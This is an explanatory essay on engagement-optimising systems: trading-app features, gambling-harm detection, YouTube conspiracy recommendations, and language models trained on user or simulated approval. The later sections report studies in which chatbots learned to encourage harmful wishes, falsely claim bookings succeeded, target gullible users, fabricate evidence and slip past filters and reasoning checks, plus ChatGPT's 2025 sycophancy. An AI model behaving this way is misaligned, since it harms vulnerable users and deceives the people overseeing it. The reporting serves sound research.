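The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, tested two features of trading apps in *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022). About 2,400 Canadians traded on a simulated platform. The researchers randomly assigned some to receive points for trading, others to see a list of the most traded shares, and a control group to receive neither. The points were worth almost nothing, but people who received them made 39% more trades than the control group. The list increased trading in the shares it named by 14%.

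In a follow-up experiment, the regulator tested social features. A feed of other users' comments raised trading in promoted shares by about 12%, and a tool for copying other people's trades raised it by about 18%.

| Feature | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Points for trading | 39% more trades |
| List of the most traded shares | 14% more trading in those shares |
| Social feed | About 12% more trading in promoted shares |
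| Copying other people's trades | About 18% more trading in promoted shares |

Because the researchers assigned the features at random, the features must have caused the differences. But the experiments measured how much people traded, and trading more does not always mean taking more risk. Someone who sells a volatile share and buys a safe fund has traded twice and reduced their risk. Frequent trading does tend to be expensive. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Barber and Odean found that the most active American households in their sample earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%.

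The money was also imaginary. People in a simulation may chase points because there is little else to do, and they might be more careful with their savings. On the other hand, people can form a habit over years of using a real app, and the participants had only one short session.

No AI chose what participants saw, and everyone in a group had the same features. The experiments don't show whether points work best on people who are impulsive or have a gambling problem. But if a broker ran the same test on its customers and kept the version that produced the most trades, it would keep the points.

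Prediction markets could use the same features. Their customers trade contracts on events such as elections and football matches, and exchanges such as Kalshi charge fees on trades, so they profit from trading whatever the outcome. The effects could be quite different from those in the Ontario experiments, which involved only shares, because a contract that pays out the same day is closer to a bet than to an investment.

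### Using the same data to protect people

Transactions that can predict who will respond to an offer should also help identify who has a gambling problem. In *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec*, Murch, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) gave a standard questionnaire to about 9,000 customers of a Canadian gambling site and trained models to predict their answers from their betting records. Given one person with a serious gambling problem and one without, the best model gave the first a higher risk score about 84% of the time.

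That is good enough to be useful but would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 customers have a serious problem, and a model flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. It flags 16 of the 20, along with 196 people who have no such problem. If the company blocks all 212 from betting, it will annoy many customers and lose their business, but if it sends them all a bonus, it loses very little by being wrong about most of them. The same model is therefore much easier to use for marketing than for protection, even for a company with no wish to exploit anyone.

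False alarms are less of a problem when the response is mild, such as a phone call. In *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019) tested phone calls and letters with Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. They randomly assigned about 3,000 customers from the top 0.5% by spending to a phone call about their losses, a letter, or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the no-contact group.

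So protection can work, at least for a few months and at a company whose owner is not mainly after profit. The experiment does not show that AI is needed, because the researchers picked people only by how much they spent. It also could not show whether some of them moved their betting to another site.

Detection can also fail badly. Luke Ashton, a Betfair customer, died by suicide in 2021, and an inquest heard that the company's algorithm had rated him as low risk. His family sued Betfair's operator for negligence. The High Court dismissed the claim in November 2026 and refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*). According to Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, the ruling narrows the circumstances in which an operator can be held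 to have known about a customer's disorder.

In both Ashton's case and RTM's, much depends on what the company knew. This could discourage companies from building models that correctly identify problem gamblers, since that knowledge could later be used against them in court, while a company with a poor model may be able to say it didn't know. Britain's licensing rules create the opposite incentive. They require online operators to look for signs of harm and to stop marketing to customers who show strong ones, and the regulator can fine a company that fails to look.

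## YouTube recommendations and conspiracy videos

In the late 2010s, critics accused YouTube's recommender system of convincing large numbers of ordinary viewers of conspiracy theories by leading them down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos. The trait being exploited would be suspicion, though a taste for excitement may matter too. Unlike a bookmaker's records, which show how much a customer has lost, YouTube's records show only that someone watched a video, not whether it convinced them that the moon landings were fake.

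### Why conspiracy theories hold attention

A conspiracy theory blames events on a group secretly working together to do harm. It describes a threat, which people tend to notice, and a mystery that never has to end. Believers can treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up and contrary evidence as planted by the plotters, so they always have a reason to watch another video. Anxiety and uncertainty make people more open to such theories, which then tend to increase those feelings.

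Conspiracy theories can also be entertaining. Van Prooijen, Ligthart and colleagues (2021) compare them to scary films and detective novels in *The entertainment value of conspiracy theories*. In their first experiment, 300 British people read one of two articles about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. One said that somebody had started the fire deliberately and hidden the truth, and the other said it was an accident. The articles had the same length and structure, but people who read the conspiracy version found it more entertaining (3.4 against 2.7 on a five-point scale), reported more intense emotions and believed more strongly in a conspiracy (2.8 against 1.7). An experiment with 301 Americans, about the death of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, gave similar results, with a smaller effect on belief.

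A third experiment varied the style of a text about an election in an invented country. Neither version mentioned a conspiracy, but people who read the exciting one thought cheating and plots were more likely. The exciting version also described a very close race between candidates who were angry with each other, which is a fair reason to expect some cheating, so entertainment alone may not explain the difference.

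People who generally seek intense experiences believed slightly more in well-known conspiracy theories, but this trait explained only about 3% of the variation in belief. Van Prooijen and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone would have chosen to read a second article. Their results make it plausible that conspiracy videos raise engagement, but don't show that they do.

### Watch time and the change of 2019

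YouTube publicly explained in 2012 why it focused on watch time, and *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) still describes YouTube's recommender as optimising predicted watch time. The company says other measures also count, and its product chief denied that extreme content produces more engagement. Outsiders can't check either statement without the company's data.

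On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The videos stayed on the site. That June, YouTube said that watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by more than 50%, and in December it put the fall at 70%.

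Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked this from outside YouTube in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube recommended next. They then used a classifier to estimate from the title, transcript and comments whether each of the most recommended videos promoted a conspiracy theory.

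The share of conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around the start of June 2019 before rising again. When Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations that appeared beside popular videos, the share in early 2020 was only 40% lower than at the time of the announcement.

The change was also selective. Flat-earth videos and false claims about vaccines had nearly disappeared from the recommendations, but YouTube was still recommending videos about secret alien technology, prophecies and QAnon, a theory about a hidden cabal in the American government. Ten channels that once supplied more than a fifth of the recommended conspiracy videos now supplied less than 0.5%. The share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to a quarter.

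This audit is the best evidence that YouTube once recommended conspiracy videos to people who had shown no interest in them. The audit's software had no viewing history, so it received the recommendations YouTube would give an unknown visitor watching the news. But nobody knows how many real visitors clicked on the conspiracy videos, or what those who did came to believe. The audit also ended in early 2020, and the system it tested no longer exists.

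### How people reached extreme channels

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, followed real people instead. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended. The study covered "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. These categories overlap with conspiracy videos but do not match them exactly.

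Only 6% of participants watched any videos from extremist channels, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels. About 85% of the views were by people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Nearly half of the views came directly from other sites, such as social networks and search engines.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes under a strict definition. A person had to follow a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel than the one they were watching, without subscribing to any channel of that kind. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. For extremist channels alone, it happened to 1% of participants. These figures are low, but if the sample represents American adults, 3% would be several million people in about five months.

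Unlike the Twitter audit, this research measured a relevant trait in advance, through questions about hostility towards women that participants answered in 2018. The statistical model predicted that those with the lowest hostility scores would watch alternative channels for less than a minute a week, and those with the highest for more than six hours. The attitude therefore came before the viewing that the researchers recorded, but it may not have come before all viewing of these channels. Some participants could have found them through recommendations before 2019 and subscribed then, much as users of X kept following accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

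### Bots that follow and people who choose

Tracking people shows what they watch, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else. A bot that always clicks on a recommendation shows where the system leads someone who makes no choices, though few people use YouTube like that. If the bot ends up watching conspiracy videos, a real person with the same history might have chosen even more of them.

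Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two designs. They took the viewing histories of real Americans from 2021 and 2022, including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules, such as always playing the first recommendation in the sidebar. The researchers calculated:

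preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

On average, people chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have led them to. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Results were similar when channels were scored on how "anti-establishment" they were, which is closer to suspicion than partisanship is.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

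The finding is strong evidence that YouTube has not pulled passive viewers towards the extremes since 2019. It is weaker evidence that recommendations make no difference to people already drawn to extreme videos. Suppose one recommendation in ten is a conspiracy video and a suspicious person picks it every time. A bot that chooses at random will watch one conspiracy video in ten, while the person will watch only conspiracy videos. The formula attributes the whole difference to the person's preference, but the person could find these videos so easily only because the list kept including one. Earlier recommendations also shaped the person's real viewing history.

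*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) compared real users who chose videos freely with users who followed rules. According to a summary by The NESS (2026), a blog, the ideological differences between the recommended videos largely disappeared when people followed rules. The recommender kept offering videos on the topic people were watching, but these did not become more and more extreme. The Markup reports that the project began in 2020.

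Two other studies found that YouTube gives more conspiracy material to people who seem to want it. In *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* (2023), 20 logged-in bots watched 15 videos each. Those that watched conspiracy videos quickly received many more of them on the homepage, and this change was much harder to reverse than to start. The other study, described in Techyes' *YouTube's recommendations pushed election denial content to election deniers*, found that people who doubted the result of the 2020 American election were recommended more videos about election fraud than other people were, although the numbers were fairly low.

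These findings are compatible with those of Hosseinmardi and colleagues, because a recommender can show someone prone to suspicion more conspiracy videos than it shows other people, but fewer than that person would choose on their own.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer audits of short videos mostly found that recommendations drift in a harmless direction. Tubefilter (2025) reports that YouTube Shorts, the site's short-video feed, tends to move viewers from politics to entertainment. The starting videos covered subjects such as Taiwan's presidential election, so this result provides little evidence about conspiracy theories. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that both Shorts and ordinary YouTube lead towards videos with higher engagement, and that Shorts does so sooner and more strongly. The two results are consistent if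 most people find entertainment more engaging.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, directly tested how TikTok recommends videos about conspiracy theories. In September 2025, they gave each of 32 bots an interest in a divisive topic by having it search for and watch 25 videos about it. The bots then used TikTok's main feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. A language model judged each video, and the bots watched, liked and bookmarked those that matched their topic and opinion, as well as any cooking videos.

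| Topic (eight bots each) | Videos on the topic in 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds of all the bots except those interested in politics. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking overtook them after five days. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics that attract misinformation. That may be right, but the bots also liked every cooking video they saw, which could have led TikTok to recommend more of them. A real person preoccupied with a conspiracy might skip the cooking videos.

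Results from the flat-earth bots also show that the suppression was incomplete. Bots that liked videos supporting the theory received mostly supporting videos, while those that liked videos debunking it received few on the topic, about eight on average. TikTok may have more videos that support the theory, but believers still see more of them while sceptics are mostly shown other topics.

In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) examined what would happen if a language model ranked YouTube's recommendations. They used the histories of 97 Americans from 2021 and 2022 and the 30 videos YouTube had recommended at each step. Among right-leaning viewers, YouTube placed a conspiratorial or extreme video above another video 48% of the time, about what chance would produce. The table gives the corresponding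 percentage for three language models.

| Model | Told to match the viewer's history | Also told to add variety and demote such videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 24% |

Two of the three models moved such videos up when their only goal was to match what the person had been watching. A short instruction reversed this, so the outcome depends heavily on what the designers ask for.

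The 48% doesn't fully clear YouTube, because it describes only the order of the 30 videos, not how YouTube picked them. The researchers' measure classed about a fifth of the top five recommendations to these viewers as conspiratorial or extreme. The measure overcounts, since nearly four in ten of the videos it flagged in a test were false alarms, but even a corrected share would probably be well above the share most people see.

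YouTube's recommendations may also respond to misinformation that people read on other websites. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) reports preliminary results from bots that read articles containing misinformation elsewhere and then opened YouTube. The recommended videos became more similar to known false claims, by 0.013 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, when the browser allowed tracking but not when it blocked it. The shift is tiny, and it could reflect videos that debunk false claims, since those would also resemble the claims.

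All these findings may go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results were valid only for a short time.

### Whether recommendations change beliefs

An audit with bots can't show whether recommendations make people more suspicious. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that resembled YouTube. Slanting the recommendations had little effect on political beliefs. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, and the experiments measured polarisation, not belief in conspiracies.

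*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) covered August 2021 to August 2022. It compared 52 Americans who became more willing to support illegal or violent action for a cause with 286 whose attitudes stayed about the same. The first group watched videos with 13% more language expressing grievance and 7% more expressing anger. But their exposure to both fell over the year, whereas a rabbit hole should have made it rise. The data did not include YouTube's recommendations, so the difference between the groups could come from the viewers, the recommender or both.

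The evidence since 2019 supports neither charge for most users, who rarely see conspiracy videos. The system seems to show a small group of already suspicious users more videos that match their suspicions, though probably fewer than they would choose themselves. Before 2019, it recommended conspiracy videos much more widely and may have made some people suspicious who were not before, but nobody recorded their beliefs at the time.

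Whether recommending conspiracy videos to people who are already suspicious counts as exploitation depends on whether they are glad they watched them, which no audit has measured. YouTube could find out by surveying users to measure their suspicion, then removing personalised conspiracy recommendations for a random half of them. It would need to log what both halves were offered and what they chose, and survey them again after several months. If people who were trusting at the start ended up less suspicious without the recommendations than with them, the recommender had been creating suspicion. If only the already suspicious users watched less, and they preferred the new feed, the recommender had been exploiting their suspicion. If they looked for the same videos elsewhere, it had mostly been saving them a search.

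## Language models trained to please simulated audiences

A large language model, an AI system trained on text to write and converse, can produce something new for each person, whereas YouTube can recommend only existing videos. If a company trains a model to win approval, the model may learn to write whatever does so, including things that few human writers would publish under their own names.

Two experiments tested this with simulated users, which are language models that play the part of people and supply the feedback. This avoided putting real people at risk, but how well the results apply to them depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them.

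### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training. Another model had written about 130,000 opening situations for them, such as a smoker asking whether it was too late to quit. They then repeated a loop:

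1. The chatbot replies to a fresh sample of these situations.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers count the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignore the rest.
4. They train the chatbot to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.
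5. The updated chatbot goes back to step 1.

This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The chatbot trained on simulated people, much as the adversary trained against a model of human choice, but the chatbot could send them any text.

Williams and colleagues tried four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful wish, such as to gamble, drink or hit someone | To encourage the wish |
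| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, which a hidden error blocked | To claim that the booking had worked, or to put the user off |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that revealed the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the chatbot had behaved well, apart from some of its advice and a good deal of political agreement. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it for gambling money. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the stock so nobody would notice.

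Some of the settings were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest buying a ticket, which may have helped the chatbot discover the tactic of discouraging the user. In the advice setting, users who did the risky thing enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would.

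### When only 2% of users reward harm

A gameable user is someone a chatbot can get positive feedback from by harmful means. At first, every simulated user was gameable. That makes sense for the booking setting, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people with a drinking problem would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users.

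Even when only 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It could tell them apart because it received notes on each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might provide. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Such notes make the task easy, so the researchers also tried weaker cues, this time with half of the users gameable:

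- **Obvious messages, no notes.** The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with notes.
- **Ambiguous messages, no notes.** It struggled to tell users apart from a single message but managed easily when the conversation had two turns.
- **Identical openings.** It could learn who was gameable only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
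- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained chatbot more careful at first. The colour result shows that a cue needs no inherent connection to vulnerability, only a correlation with it in the data. Even if a company deleted every mention of gullibility from its users' profiles, the chatbot could still learn to identify vulnerable users from other cues.

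Being rare can protect gameable users if a chatbot can't tell who they are, as an invented example shows. Suppose a harmful reply gains one rating point from a gameable user and loses one from anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot can't tell which, it gets the best ratings by behaving well with everyone. Now suppose that 90% of gameable users mention a certain worry, and 1% of other users do. Among 1,000 people, about 18 gameable users and 10 others will mention it. Each of these 28 people has a 64% chance of being gameable, so the chatbot gets higher ratings by giving them all the harmful reply, including the 10 who aren't gameable.

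Half the users in the tests with weaker cues were gameable, so those tests don't show that a chatbot could pick out 2% of users by their favourite colour. In all the tests, the researchers designed the gullible simulated users to reward harmful advice and tested whether the chatbot would learn this in training, so the results don't show that gullible people really reward such advice.

### Why standard tests and safeguards failed

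Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two tests of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. One added a user's guess to a quiz question. The other asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics that the user said they liked or disliked. A third test measured toxic language.

None of these tests contains a troubled person asking for permission to do something harmful. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was gameable, and when 2% were, the chatbot looked the same as before training. A better test would use conversations like those in the training data, but usually only the company that trained the model has that data.

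The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful replies in the therapy setting hardly fell, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the chatbot's scores on the standard tests improved, so a company using this method could believe it had solved the problem.

Their other safeguard was a second language model that removed harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from inventing bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of going instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second model often missed this, although its instructions explained that users could not see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

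In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. When the researchers had it write out its reasons before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. The researchers used an extreme prompt to get detailed reasons, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. But if a model can exploit people while giving kind reasons, checking its written reasoning for bad intentions will not reveal the harm.

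### What "Moloch's Bargain" measured

The chatbots in that experiment tried to please one user at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience. The title is their term for competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty and safety.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The models were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variation called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

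Their best-known result is that a 7.5% rise in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% means that posts by the trained Qwen model beat posts by the untrained one 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. It doesn't mean 7.5% more likes, and nobody measured time spent.

The 188.6% increase was from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The Llama model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the same training method.

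El and Zou also use "disinformation" in a narrow sense. They asked another language model whether a post contained any figures that the article did not. In their example, an article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post says 80. This test would count a correct figure from another source as disinformation and would miss a false claim without a number.

The table shows how often the judging model flagged each problem before and after training with text feedback.

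| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist language in a campaign statement | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Added figures in a campaign statement | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Added figures in a social media post | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in a post | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

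The main evidence for the bargain is that most of the rates rose, but many of the changes are small. The study's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise also comes entirely from one of the judging model's three runs. In the other two, the model flagged the same share of pitches before and after training. The headline election result likewise combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

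The added figures cannot explain all of Qwen's success on social media. Even if every post with an added figure would have lost without it, the figures would account for at most 4.8 of the 7.5 points. The rest may have come from better writing, or from distortions that the judging model didn't check for.

The simulated audience was also odd, since it was drawn from a set of character descriptions that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading pitches and populist language still increased on average, but added figures in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. How a model learns to mislead therefore seems to depend on the audience it is trained to please.

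El and Zou tested only the sales task with real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so they closely predicted people's average preference. The statistical test treated the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than it appears.

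The check also can't show that people were deceived, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. People preferred the trained pitches, but nearly all of these were honest, as far as the judging model could tell.

### Later tests and stronger models

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a setting where fabricated claims are easier to detect. Their models played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a judging model could check every claim against it, not only the numbers. A simulated juror reported how likely it was to convict, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in this probability over three turns.

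Training raised the average shift in a hard-to-persuade juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

Wei and colleagues then examined which of 42 tactics were associated with larger shifts in belief. Misrepresentation, false information and logical argument all were. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could strengthen whichever appeared first in training. Some of the fabrications were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies, because the models also became worse at recognising their own false claims.

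The attempts at prevention had mixed results, as they had for Williams and colleagues. Instructions about honest persuasion and practice on honest examples helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Models taught to spot invented evidence became almost perfect at it, but the way they argued barely changed. Penalising each dishonest tactic worked best and cut the number of such tactics by more than half. However, the models then became only about a quarter more persuasive than before training, so a company whose income depends on persuasion would lose money by using the penalty.

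This supports the general pattern well because the researchers used a different task and a better measure of invented claims. But the same language model both acted as the juror and checked the claims, and the trained models were again small.

Tests on more capable models have mostly changed the models' instructions or circumstances rather than their training. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful memes an average of 14.8 percentage points more often when told that their economic survival was at risk. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models ran competing businesses and emailed one another. A classifier judged 12.6% of 2,583 emails to be misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails.

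These results weaken the hope that better models will be too honest to mislead anyone, but they do not show that training a leading model on users' approval would teach it to pick out vulnerable users. A stronger model might resist such training for longer, or it might find the users whose approval can be gamed sooner.

### How far simulated users stand for real ones

In three of their four settings, Williams and colleagues simulated the user with the same Llama model from which they trained the chatbot, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit quirks of Llama rather than human weaknesses. El and Zou raise the related problem that a simulated audience may favour writing that resembles its own.

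Real users can also check a model's claims against what they already know or later learn. Someone whose flight was never booked will find out at the airport, and a reader who knows how many people died in a bombing can reject a post that gives the wrong number. Simulated users rarely get to give delayed feedback. But many real users also rate responses immediately, and a company that trains on those ratings will reward a false claim that a flight was booked before the user discovers the problem.

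Meta has tried a similar method on real users, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when people would give a reply from the Meta AI chatbot a heart, called a Love reaction. They then trained a chatbot to write replies with a higher predicted chance of a heart while scoring well on helpfulness and safety.

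In a live A/B test, the chatbot version trained hardest to earn heart reactions received 28% more of them, a rise from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Training on real approval can therefore produce behaviour nobody intended. This behaviour was mostly harmless, but it would tend to shorten conversations, so a system that maximises approval will not always maximise the time people spend chatting.

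The experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently. Han and colleagues compared average reactions overall and by type of conversation, and neither comparison would reveal harm to a small group. Feedback was also much sparser than in the simulations, where every conversation received a score. Still, the prediction model learned from 100,000 replies that had received a heart. If 2% of those came from gameable users, it had 2,000 such examples, and its input included up to ten earlier turns of each conversation. That may be enough to learn whom to flatter, but finding out would require a separate test.

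*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* suggests how to design a test for manipulation. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether those tactics change what people believe and do. Simulations can provide the first measurement quite cheaply, but the second requires human participants.

### Writing content instead of choosing it

Companies already train models to write for engagement. Meta trained a model to write new adverts using click data from adverts that differed only in their text, much like Upworthy's headline tests. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-week test of the model in 2024 with about 35,000 American advertisers. Those with the new model had a click rate about 6.7% higher than those with the old one, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%.

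Meta's model applies what it learned from past tests to every advert it writes, whereas an Upworthy test improved one headline. However, the model learned from old data in a single round, and advertisers chose which of its texts to use. The experiment measured clicks, which don't indicate whether the more successful adverts were also less accurate.

Meta's social chatbots go further because no person approves each message. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement. They relied mainly on trained reviewers' preferences, but also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The model can also add a picture without being asked, to enliven the chat.

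Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, the best by 19.4% among people who used the chatbots at all. The other version lowered engagement per active user by 2.9%, even though the preference model predicted that people would prefer its replies to the previous version's an unusually high 70.7% of the time on real users' conversations. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well with the preference model instead of replies that people liked. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the predicted preference rate below 65%.

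Such errors limit how far a company can optimise against a model of its users, but they do not protect users from exploitation, because engineers correct them to raise engagement. The successful versions do not prove that anyone was exploited either, since people may simply have enjoyed talking to a better character.

An optimiser that can write content can exploit a vulnerability in ways that a recommender system can't. A recommender can show a pharmacist with a scratch-card problem only the gambling videos that already exist, none of them made for her, whereas a language model can write to her personally for almost nothing. The model can also make up a fact if no true one is persuasive enough, while a recommender can only show falsehoods that other people have made up. Conversation gives the model information that a list of clicks may lack, as the chatbot's success after a second turn showed.

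Harm may also be harder for outsiders to find. Researchers could collect and study the conspiracy videos that YouTube recommended because anyone could watch them. A language model's reply may exist only in one person's chat and the company's records. Researchers can sample replies with bots that pose as users, but the bots would have to display the cues that elicit harmful replies, and outsiders may not know what those are.

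One safety advantage of generated content is that a company can give the language model instructions and check each reply before anyone reads it, whereas it has little control over what people upload. The experiments suggest that neither instructions nor checks are enough while the model is still rewarded for harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned behaviour that the checks missed, and Wei and colleagues' models sometimes wrote in their reasoning which tactics were forbidden and then used them.

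## ChatGPT's 2025 sycophancy and delusional conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on user ratings. This version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. That spring and summer, some people developed delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence) during long conversations with ChatGPT. There is good evidence that user ratings helped make the chatbot sycophantic. It is much harder to show that a sycophantic chatbot makes people delusional, although public discussion often treats the two problems as one.

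### A new reward for user ratings

In the last stage of training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included newer data and changes to the chatbot's memory.

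Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in an early assessment OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

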